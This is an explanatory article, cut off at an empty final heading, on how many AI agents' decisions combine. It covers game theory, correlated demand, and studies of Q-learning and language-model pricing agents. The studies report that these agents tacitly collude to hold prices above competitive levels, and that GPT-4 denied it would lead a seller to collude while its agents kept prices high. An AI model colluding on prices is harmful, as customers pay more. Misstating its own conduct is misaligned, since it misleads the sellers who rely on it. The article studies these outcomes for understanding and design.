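# How the decisions of many independent AI agents add up to collective outcomes

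## How separate decisions produce a shared result

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers whose results depend on one another's choices. Markets, roads and computer networks are examples. Economists have long studied how people and firms behave in these systems, and AI programs now act in them too. Here, an *agent* is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal set by a person or firm. A *language-model agent* makes its choices using a large language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. An agent can serve its own user sensibly and still add to a result that no user wanted. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents competing for a job queue with limited capacity sent 2.4 million requests in a single run, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

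Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call such a result emergent behaviour, meaning that it arises from the interaction and nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of the single components. They add that the whole system may not behave well even if every component does. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents that each follow their own user faithfully will still come into conflict if the users' interests diverge.

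### Two ways to end up worse off

In game theory, a *game* consists of players, the actions open to each, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of actions, which is a number measuring how good the outcome is for that player. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' actions. An *equilibrium* is a set of actions in which every player is making a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own action. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

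The standard demonstration is the prisoner's dilemma, which grew out of an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. Staying silent is "cooperating" (with the other robber) and confessing is "defecting". The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). The first number in each pair is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

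| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. Defection is the best response either way, so both defect and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

The problem is an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that an agent does not count when it makes a choice. In this table, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 2, which is the size of the externality. Each switch therefore lowers the total, from 6 to 5 and then to 4, even though the player who makes it gains.

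Larger groups make this worse because each member bears less of the damage they cause. In Garrett Hardin's example of the common pasture, each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass. Suppose the cow earns 1 and does 5 worth of damage. A herdsman alone on the land would bear all the damage, so he would not add the cow. If a hundred herdsmen share the land, each bears only 0.05 worth of damage from his own extra cow, so they all add one.

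All of this assumes that the players meet only once. Skyrms applies the same payoffs to a repeated game with a 60% chance of another round after each one, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Each player either always defects or plays "Trigger", cooperating until the other defects and then never cooperating again. Two Trigger players get 3 each per round, or 7.5 in total. A permanent defector who meets a Trigger player gets 4 once and 2 a round afterwards, or 7 in total, so defecting against Trigger is now the worse choice. It becomes the better choice again if the chance of another round falls below 50%. But two permanent defectors get 5 each, and a Trigger player who meets one gets only 4. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, but two players using Trigger are now in equilibrium too, and both get more.

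Agents who deal with each other repeatedly can reach an outcome that is better for them but worse for others. For example, sellers who meet every day can keep prices high without any agreement or message, which economists call tacit collusion. Their customers then pay more.

A game with a good equilibrium and a worse but safer one is called a *stag hunt*, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing.

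| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither hunter gains by harming the other. If one hunts the stag, the other's best response is to join in. They keep hunting hares because each doubts that the other will go for the stag. The stag yields 4 if the partner joins and 0 otherwise, while a hare yields 3 for certain, so a hunter needs to be more than 75% sure of the partner to prefer the stag. A hunter who puts the chance at 50% expects only 2 from the stag and takes the hare.

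The confidence each hunter needs in the others rises quickly as the group grows. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the hunt needs all ten hunters, and each turns up independently with the same probability. That probability must now exceed about 97%, or about 99.7% with a hundred hunters. David Hume recognised this effect of group size in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

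Two hunters who both chase hares are in a *coordination failure*, an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could reach but persists because no one gains by changing course alone. Read loosely, this definition also covers mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but the two games differ when one player moves first and the other can see the move. In the stag hunt, the second hunter sees the first go after the stag and does best by following, so both reach the better outcome. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player does best by defecting even if the first cooperates. The first player can foresee this, so both still defect. Agents stuck in a stag hunt therefore need assurance about one another, while agents stuck in a one-off prisoner's dilemma need different payoffs.

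In the models that Skyrms surveys, trial and error mostly fails to lead hunters to the stag. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare is the most rewarding choice, so players who drift towards whatever works best return to it. Occasional random experiments do move the population from one equilibrium to the other, but when they are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle found that players can reach the stag equilibrium if they also learn whom to hunt with. If players change partners faster than they change prey, the stag hunters find one another, prosper, and attract imitators. People in laboratory experiments also hunt stag more readily than the more pessimistic models predict.

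### When to match and when to differ

The stag hunt rewards players for making the same choice, and so does any common standard. Driving on either side of the road works, provided that everyone picks the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left). Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, although both agents had the same aim and each followed a good rule.

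In other situations, agents do better when they choose differently from one another. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two equal roads, and a trip takes 10 minutes plus a fifth of a minute for every car on the road. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 20 minutes. If they all pick the same road, each trip takes 30 minutes, though the empty road would have taken about 10.

This is why imitation helps when people choose a standard but harms when they choose how to drive somewhere. Each person who adopts a standard makes it more attractive to the next, so copying leads the group to agree, though possibly on the worse standard. On the roads, each additional driver makes the popular choice slower, and a driver who copies the people who did well yesterday runs into everyone else doing the same. Copying can fail even when the only goal is to match. In a lever-choosing game in *Zero-Shot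 Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that two players who each switch to the other's last choice will keep swapping forever. To match, one has to switch while the other stays put.

Identical agents are well suited to making the same choice but badly suited to making different ones, because copies of one model that see the same prompt draw their choices from the same probability distribution. The copies are certain to match if that distribution puts all its weight on one option, but no distribution guarantees that they differ. Even with the best distribution for differing, which is uniform over the K options, two agents choose the same option with probability 1/K. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Theory of Scene* and apply it to a task in which two agents must take eight targets, choosing simultaneously and without messages. The chance of dividing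 all eight in the minimum four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27.

They also ran the task with two copies of a Qwen model and a looser limit of ten steps. Agents using plain step-by-step reasoning completed 96.7% of episodes when a target counted only if both chose it together, but 40.7% when it counted only if exactly one chose it.

Giving the agents different labels was not enough to fix this. In the tabletop version of the task, with the model's randomness switched off, pairs labelled Leader and Follower completed no episodes, because the labels did not determine which targets each agent should take. When Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a division of labour from the scene and then take the part its label implied, success rose to 99.3% on targets the agents had to divide and 100% on those they had to share. Randomness cannot solve this problem, but agents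 can if they both see a difference between them and share a rule for using it.

Many models have trouble choosing differently from their own copies, but a capable model can do so when it has something to break the tie with. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games against copies of themselves. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the equilibrium benchmark. Several open-weight (downloadable) models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in games that reward differing, despite positive scores in games that reward matching. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well at both. Copies that draw their choices from the same distribution cannot reliably differ, so these two models presumably used some difference between the copies, most likely which was Player 1 and which was Player 2.

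### What likeness does to the total

With two agents a collision is a nuisance. With many agents that draw on one resource, the quantity that matters is total demand, and how far it swings depends on the *correlation between agents*, the degree to which they make the same choice at the same time. Let N agents each have a demand with variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. Then

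$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{total demand}) = N s^2 \left(1 + (N-1)\,r\right)$$

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of agents. The individual variances add up to N times s². There are N(N−1) ordered pairs, and each contributes r times s². The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, so as N increases, the covariances soon outweigh the individual variances even when r is modest.

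If 100 agents each use a service in a given minute with probability one half, the expected number of users is 50, and the variance for each agent is ½ × ½ = 0.25.

- If r is 0, the variance is 100 × 0.25 = 25 and the standard deviation is 5. Demand above 60 turns up in about 2 minutes out of 100.
- If r is 0.2, the variance is 25 × (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 520 and the standard deviation is about 23. How often demand passes 60 now depends on where the correlation comes from, but under one common model it is about one minute in three.
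- If r is 1, everybody comes or nobody does, and the standard deviation is 50.

In all three cases, the average is 50 and each agent, watched alone, behaves the same way. The formula also covers agents that take turns. When r is −1/99, the variance is zero and exactly 50 agents come every minute, so a very slight tendency for each pair of agents to avoid each other is enough to remove the swings.

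The variation caused by correlated decisions remains however many agents are added. At r = 0, the standard deviation falls from 5% of the population with 100 agents to 0.5% with 10,000, but at r = 0.2 it falls only from 23% to 22%. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) write the same formula for the average action instead of the total and call the part that never shrinks a floor. They estimated it by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and comparing the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between price and value did not explain. The floor was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of nearly one half. The correlation was higher between more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

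One way to make agents act less alike is to use a *mixed population*, a group whose agents run different models, methods or instructions. Agents may act alike for at least two reasons. The first is that they share a model. When 30 agents on the same model started a programming project at the same time, Anthropic found that 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The second is that they share a situation, since different models that read the same news or hit the same limit at the same moment may react alike. Mixing models can reduce only the similarity that comes from the model. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than they did in its experiments, because their histories and instructions will differ. That seems right, though nobody has yet measured how much more they vary.

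### Four questions for any case

Which of these outcomes a group of agents reaches depends on the answers to four questions.

- What do the agents observe? A hunter who sees the other set off after the stag can follow safely. Drivers who all see the same empty road may all take it.
- What earns each agent a reward? The payoffs decide whether an agent gains by harming the rest, by matching them or by keeping out of their way, and whether people outside the game bear the cost.
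- How alike are the agents? This covers the models they run, the instructions they follow and the information they share.
- Who can change the rules? Economists call the deliberate choice of rules *mechanism design*: setting up the game so that self-interested choices lead to a wanted result. A road authority can charge a toll and a platform can assign turns, but a single user who tells an agent to hold back may only lose a place in the queue.

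## Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Sellers who reset their prices every day play a repeated game much like the one in which two Trigger players kept cooperating. In each round, every seller picks a price without knowing what the others will pick. Customers then buy, and the sellers see one another's prices before the next round. A lower price wins customers from rivals but earns less on each sale. The *competitive price* is the equilibrium when each seller weighs these two effects for the current round only. The *monopoly price* would give all the sellers together the greatest profit. Economists place a market between these two points with a profit index:

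$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers do as well as a monopolist would.

### How punishment can hold prices up

Suppose two sellers offer identical products and earn 50 each per round at the monopoly price. A seller that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost 100 in that round. The other seller then drops to the competitive price forever, and with identical products neither makes any profit at that price. Whether cheating pays depends on the *discount factor* δ, which is how much one unit of profit in the next round is worth now. It does the same job as the chance of another round in Skyrms's game. Keeping the price high is at least as good as cheating if

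$$50 + 50\delta + 50\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 100, \quad\text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the high price is worth 1,000 to a seller and cheating is worth 100. If ten sellers split the same 100, each earns 10 per round and the threshold discount factor rises to 0.9, so high prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers.

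This is Skyrms's Trigger applied to prices, and economists call it *grim trigger*. The threat is credible because a seller whose rival charges the competitive price does best by charging it too. Milder *trigger strategies* punish for a few rounds and then go back to the high price. As in Skyrms's game, there is also a worse equilibrium for the sellers, in which they charge the competitive price in every round, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium they will reach.

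American law mostly leaves tacit collusion alone. As Dorner (2021) explains in *Algorithmic collusion*, the Sherman Act forbids agreements to limit competition, so courts usually look for evidence that the firms communicated. The judge Stephen Breyer gave the practical reason that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react. Leaving tacit collusion alone does little harm if it is rare. In early laboratory experiments, people often managed to collude tacitly in markets with two sellers but almost never in markets with four. The concern is that learning programs will be better at it than people are.

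### How Q-learning works

*Q-learning* is a trial-and-error method that needs no knowledge of the market. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation (or *state*) it can be in and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. In every round, the program does the following:

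1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random in order to explore.
3. It observes its profit π and the new situation s′.
4. It moves the estimate for the price it charged part of the way towards what it has just learned:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

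The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, for example, an old estimate of 5, a profit of 0.32 and a best estimate of 6 in the new row give a new estimate of 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6), or about 5.15.

The program updates only one cell per round, so it learns slowly, and a wrong estimate for a price it has stopped charging stays wrong. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy if it explores enough, but that guarantee fails when a rival is also learning, because the environment keeps changing.

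### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set such programs against each other in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main experiment, two sellers make slightly different products at a cost of 1 per unit. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

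where the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. At the competitive price, each seller earns 0.22 per round and 94% of customers buy something. At the monopoly price, each earns 0.34 and only 73% buy.

The programs could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. They remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which makes 225 situations and, with 15 prices in each, 3,375 cells. Their discount factor was 0.95. They chose at random at first, and the probability of a random choice shrank steadily. In the runs that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it was still 67% after 100,000 rounds but below 2% after a million. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted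 from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how much the programs explored.

Over 1,000 sessions, the profit index averaged 0.85, so each seller earned about 44% more than under competition. The index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates. Changes to the market lowered it by varying amounts.

| Change to the main experiment | Profit index |
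|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 0.16 |

The last row matters most for the interpretation. Punishment can deter a seller only if the seller values future profits, and the high prices nearly disappeared when the programs gave future profits no weight. (The coarse price grid alone can produce an index of 0.12.) The high prices also nearly disappeared when the programs had no memory and so could not react to a price cut.

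Calvano and colleagues then tested for punishment directly. After the programs had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single round and let both follow their learned tables afterward. When the settled price was 1.78, the rival responded by charging about 13% less, or 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both prices fell further in the next round, which is hard to explain if prices were simply returning to their settled level.

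The result does not depend on sellers setting prices at the same time. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Klein found that Q-learning programs also learn to collude when they take turns setting prices and have few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly settle into price cycles that still stay above the competitive level.

### Retaliation or a failure to learn

High prices can also persist because neither program has learned that it could earn more by undercutting the other. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call this "spurious" collusion, as opposed to "genuine" collusion, in which punishment sustains the high prices.

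Spurious collusion does happen. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices among Q-learning programs that had no memory or counted only the current round's profit, so retaliation could not be the cause. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues traced this to the way those programs explored. Every cell in a program's table started with an unrealistically high profit estimate. Each price the program tried earned less than estimated, so it switched to another, until its estimates matched its actual profits. It then stopped experimenting. When Calvano and colleagues used random exploration instead, programs without memory settled at about 1.07 in a market where the cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Starting values can therefore explain the high prices that Asker and co-authors found, but not those in the 2020 experiment.

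Other critics also point to exploration. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that operate batteries and concluded that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. They and Tchakarov argued in *Collusion by mistake* (2024) that more sophisticated algorithms might even increase competition.

Banchio and Mantegazza showed how two programs' errors can become linked. Their programs have no memory and play a prisoner's dilemma, so they should learn to defect. When both defect for a while, each keeps lowering its estimate of what defection earns towards the low payoff from mutual defection. The estimate for cooperation hardly changes, because neither program is cooperating. Once defection looks worse than cooperation, both switch back to cooperating at about the same time, and cooperation earns a high payoff because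 the other has switched too. Neither program gets to compare the two actions fairly, against a rival that keeps its action fixed. The effect disappears if the programs explore more, or if they update all their estimates in every round by working out what the other actions would have earned.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that firms can lock in a high price simply because they never try undercutting it while exploring. The probability of this is above zero even if every estimate starts at zero. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance during exploration can determine which price the firms end up with.

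Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel raise a more practical objection in *Artificial Collusion*. The experiments commit both firms to the same algorithm, with the same settings and starting moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperforms it. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate their software so closely. Conjeaud (2026) answers part of this objection in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* by letting each firm choose how much its own program explores. In every equilibrium, both firms still earn more than under competition, although they tend to choose more exploration than is good for their joint profit. But the firms can only adjust Q-learning, not replace it, so the model doesn't answer the main objection that a different algorithm could perform better.

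### The 2026 audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) re-examined the 2020 market in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched off learning and examined the finished tables. They found the original pattern again. When they forced one program to cut its price, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. They then ran five tests to find out whether the rival's response was punishment.

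- **Forced price rises.** They raised one program's price to the monopoly level, and the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
- **A rival that does punish.** They paired each program with a scripted seller that started at a high price and would switch to the competitive price forever if undercut. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs undercut it.
- **Reactions to other prices.** They compared each program's responses with the most profitable one-round responses. The average correlation was only 0.18.
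- **The return to high prices.** In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or price cycle, so the prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Tables filled with random numbers also returned in 70% of trials, though more slowly.
- **Room for a punishment strategy.** They wrote two punishment strategies by hand and fitted them into the same table, so the format had not prevented the programs from learning one.

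They found no punishment mechanism in any of the five, but some of these tests are weaker evidence than others. As Calvano and colleagues had pointed out in 2023, a strategy that punishes every departure from the agreed price, including a rise, can still be an equilibrium. Two sellers who punish briefly and then forgive would also return to high prices from any situation, and prices had already returned this way in 92% of sessions in the 2020 experiment. A program that has never faced an unforgiving rival has also had no chance to learn to take that rival's punishment into account.

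Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's profit calculation is more damaging. For each program, they computed the best possible plan against its partner's finished table, and on average this plan earned 17.5% more than the program's settled behaviour. The forced cut in the original test is a poor way to cheat, because the cheater goes straight back to its old table and joins in the price war. A better plan accounts for the partner's response in every later round. Both programs were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so the threat of a price war was not enough to make the high prices an equilibrium.

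This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that about half of the sessions reached an equilibrium and that programs gave up only 0.2% of their possible profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only single departures followed by a return to the learned strategy. Training also matters. Most of their pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds, and the gain from the best plan was lower, at 10.4%, in the five pairs that trained until they met the original stopping rule. With so few pairs, the size of the gap under the original conditions remains uncertain.

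The two teams agree that coordination depends on the programs having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, an index based on prices instead of profits fell from 0.67 to 0.13, roughly equivalent to a fall from 0.86 to 0.2 on the profit index. Calvano and colleagues had seen almost the same drop, but they let the programs keep learning, and profits recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Replacing one seller's program would therefore lower prices, but perhaps only temporarily.

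### Faster learners

Hundreds of thousands of rounds take a long time in most markets. If prices change once an hour, 850,000 rounds would take about 97 years. In financial markets, where programs trade far more often, the same number could pass in days.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer method called soft actor-critic. It uses one neural network to choose prices and another to estimate their value. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and the program explores more where it is less sure what to do. In the same simulated market, some pairs of programs learned within 50,000 rounds (just under six years at one round an hour) to hold prices above the competitive level and punish price cuts.

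The programs were less reliable than Q-learning. Their average profit index was about 0.30, below the 0.40 that sellers would get by choosing prices at random. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests. That figure is hard to interpret because it was 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little extra profit to protect. The programs' responses to cuts are clearer evidence. In one run that Frick mapped in detail, prices recovered after a small cut but fell to near the competitive level and stayed there after a large one. Most of the Q-learning pairs in the audit did not show this difference between small and large cuts.

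Frick describes the successful pairs as playing mutual best responses, but the tests do not fully establish this. They mostly cover single price cuts, a check that the audit found inadequate. Of the cuts that were unprofitable for one round, 83% were also unprofitable when repeated for five rounds. Nobody has yet computed the best possible plan against these programs. Frick also mentions that proximal policy optimisation, another method, passed an index of 0.80 in around 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did.

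Calvano and colleagues' explanation therefore needs to be narrower than it was in 2020. Retaliation makes a simple price cut unprofitable, but in most of the audited pairs it would not stop a seller that planned ahead. The critics have to accept that the high prices are real and easy to reproduce. Poor exploration also does not explain why randomly exploring programs price competitively when they lack memory or patience but collude when they have both. Customers pay the same either way, but the cause affects how long the high prices are likely to last. A rival with better software can bring prices down if the programs have overlooked a profitable price cut, but not if they would punish every such cut.

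### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) compares stations' margins before and after adoption. Stations that buy the software may differ from others, so the paper uses adoption across a station's brand to help separate the software's effect from that of the station's own circumstances.

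Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted it, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because a lone adopter should also have gained if the software had only helped stations forecast demand or save costs.

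The main weakness is that Assad and co-authors did not know which stations used the software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Random mistakes in this classification would probably make the effect look smaller than it is. But something else, such as new management, might both change a station's pricing habits and raise its margins, and they would then wrongly attribute the increase to the software.

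The study also does not show how the programs kept margins high. Margins took about two years to rise, which is consistent with programs learning, but human petrol retailers have taken about as long to learn to coordinate. Prices changed about once an hour, so two years is roughly 17,500 rounds, far too few for the Q-learning programs in the 2020 experiment to settle. The stations' software may have learned faster, been trained beforehand on past data, or followed rules that people wrote. Language models are already trained before they are put to use and may not need a long learning period.

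### Platform rules that reward price cuts

An online marketplace decides which sellers customers see, so it can make collusion harder without proving that anyone colluded. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices.

The two-seller example shows why this could work. Suppose that a seller that undercuts its rival still earns 100 in the first round, but the platform then protects its prominent position so that it earns 20 in every later round instead of nothing. Keeping the price high is now the better choice only if

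$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 100 + \frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if } \delta \ge 0.625$$

If the protected position is worth 40 a round, the threshold rises to about 0.83. At 50 a round, cheating is profitable no matter how patient the sellers are.

Learning programs have to discover the reward for a price cut by trying one, rather than working it out in advance. Conjeaud notes that some platform designs that work well in theory were harmful when Johnson and co-authors tried them on Q-learning programs. Lowering prices could require a rule that also depended on past prices and favoured a seller that had already cut its own. Such a rule deliberately treats sellers unequally, so a platform that adopts it should expect complaints from sellers that lose their place.

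## Language models that set prices

A shop that sets prices with a language model can skip the training that Q-learning needs. The owner describes the business in a few sentences and gets a price in the first round. Q-learning's long training period was the main practical reason to doubt that pricing programs would collude in real markets, so it matters whether language models also keep prices high.

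Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested this in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used to study Q-learning. The competitive price in that market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Fish and colleagues ran the main experiment on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24 and repeated part of it on GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

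### What the agents see and write

Each run lasted 300 rounds, with a separate agent for each seller. A language model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so each agent received a fresh prompt every round. The prompt contained:

- the goal, which was to maximise the user's profit in the long run
- the cost of a unit and a ceiling above which pricing made no sense
- both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, with the agent's own sales and profits
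- the notes that the agent had written to itself in the previous round, in one file for plans and another for insights
- an instruction to explain its reasoning, rewrite the notes and then name a price.

The agents did not know the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and they could not send messages. They could carry a plan from one round to the next only through their notes.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the goal that differed in a few phrases. Both included an instruction to explore many pricing strategies. The first, called the profit prompt here, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the volume prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

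In 21 runs with each prompt, GPT-4 agents ended up charging more than the competitive price under both. With the volume prompt, they charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 rounds, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the profit prompt, they charged significantly more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their joint profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit prompt whether a lower price usually sells more, the agents consistently said yes, so the volume prompt did not give them new information.

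GPT-5.2 agents with the profit prompt charged 1.79 on average (median 1.72), and their average profit corresponds to a profit index of about 0.43. The problem therefore persisted after two years of progress.

GPT-4 kept prices high in the experiment, but when asked through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it replied that it would not. An honest seller could be reassured by that answer and end up charging high prices without meaning to collude.

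### Fear of a price war

Agents with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes cause high prices or only accompany them, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting the rival instead, it fell by 0.038. Deleting the old notes cannot explain both a rise and a fall, so what the agents write to themselves affects what they charge.

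Worry about price wars explains only part of the high prices. Agents with the volume prompt charged about 0.22 more than the competitive price, and the inserted sentence raised their price by 0.058. The agents also seldom mentioned price wars outright. The term appears in 239 of 88,419 sentences across both prompts. However, the trials measured only the next price, and an agent that repeats the same worry for 300 rounds may respond more strongly.

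It is less clear that the agents would have fought a price war. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on the prices in the previous round. With the profit prompt, agents cut their prices by an average of about 0.01 after a rival cut its price by 0.10. With the volume prompt, they cut by about 0.002. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs cut their prices by about 0.24 after a forced cut. The averages for the language models could hide a sharper reaction to large cuts, but responses this small would hardly deter a seller from undercutting. When Fish and colleagues paired the two prompts, the agent with the volume prompt charged less and earned more, though both agents still charged more than the competitive price.

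### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for differences between sellers that would bring prices down. They used the same market and a downloadable DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and ran each condition 10 times. Each run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds. They gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts and short-sighted agents a factor of zero, so that only the current round's profit counted for the short-sighted ones.

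| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
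| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The third column gives the published percentages, which compare every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so the last column compares each market with the competitive price for its own number of sellers. The three sellers' price of 2.00 is the full monopoly price for a market of that size. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but their lowest price in the final round was still 15% above the competitive level on average. Adding sellers beyond three did help buyers, but the published percentages overstate how much.

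The results for patience and data fit the theory of punishment. Threats do not restrain a short-sighted seller, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices may fail to notice a cut. If it notices only half the time, the discount factor needed to sustain high prices in the earlier two-seller example rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without the data stayed at 1.60. The other agent tested higher prices, got no response, and settled at 1.55 to win a larger share of customers.

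Fish and colleagues rewrote the volume prompt to include a mild instruction to prefer early profits, saying that sooner is always better than later. The average price did not change, but the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, leads the model to reason more about it.

The results also depend on the model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-5-mini, with five runs each, two patient agents charged 2.31. As expected, the average price fell when one agent was short-sighted (to 2.00) or had less data than the other (to 2.09), but buyers still paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

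Keppo and colleagues also paired their DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program that had trained against another Q-learner. Prices never settled, and the lower of the two final prices averaged 2% above the competitive price if the program had stopped learning and 8% above it if the program was still learning. They conclude that mixing types of algorithm disrupts coordination. The result could also be because the two had never trained together, since Q-learning programs from separate training runs also fail to coordinate at first.

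### Models from different companies

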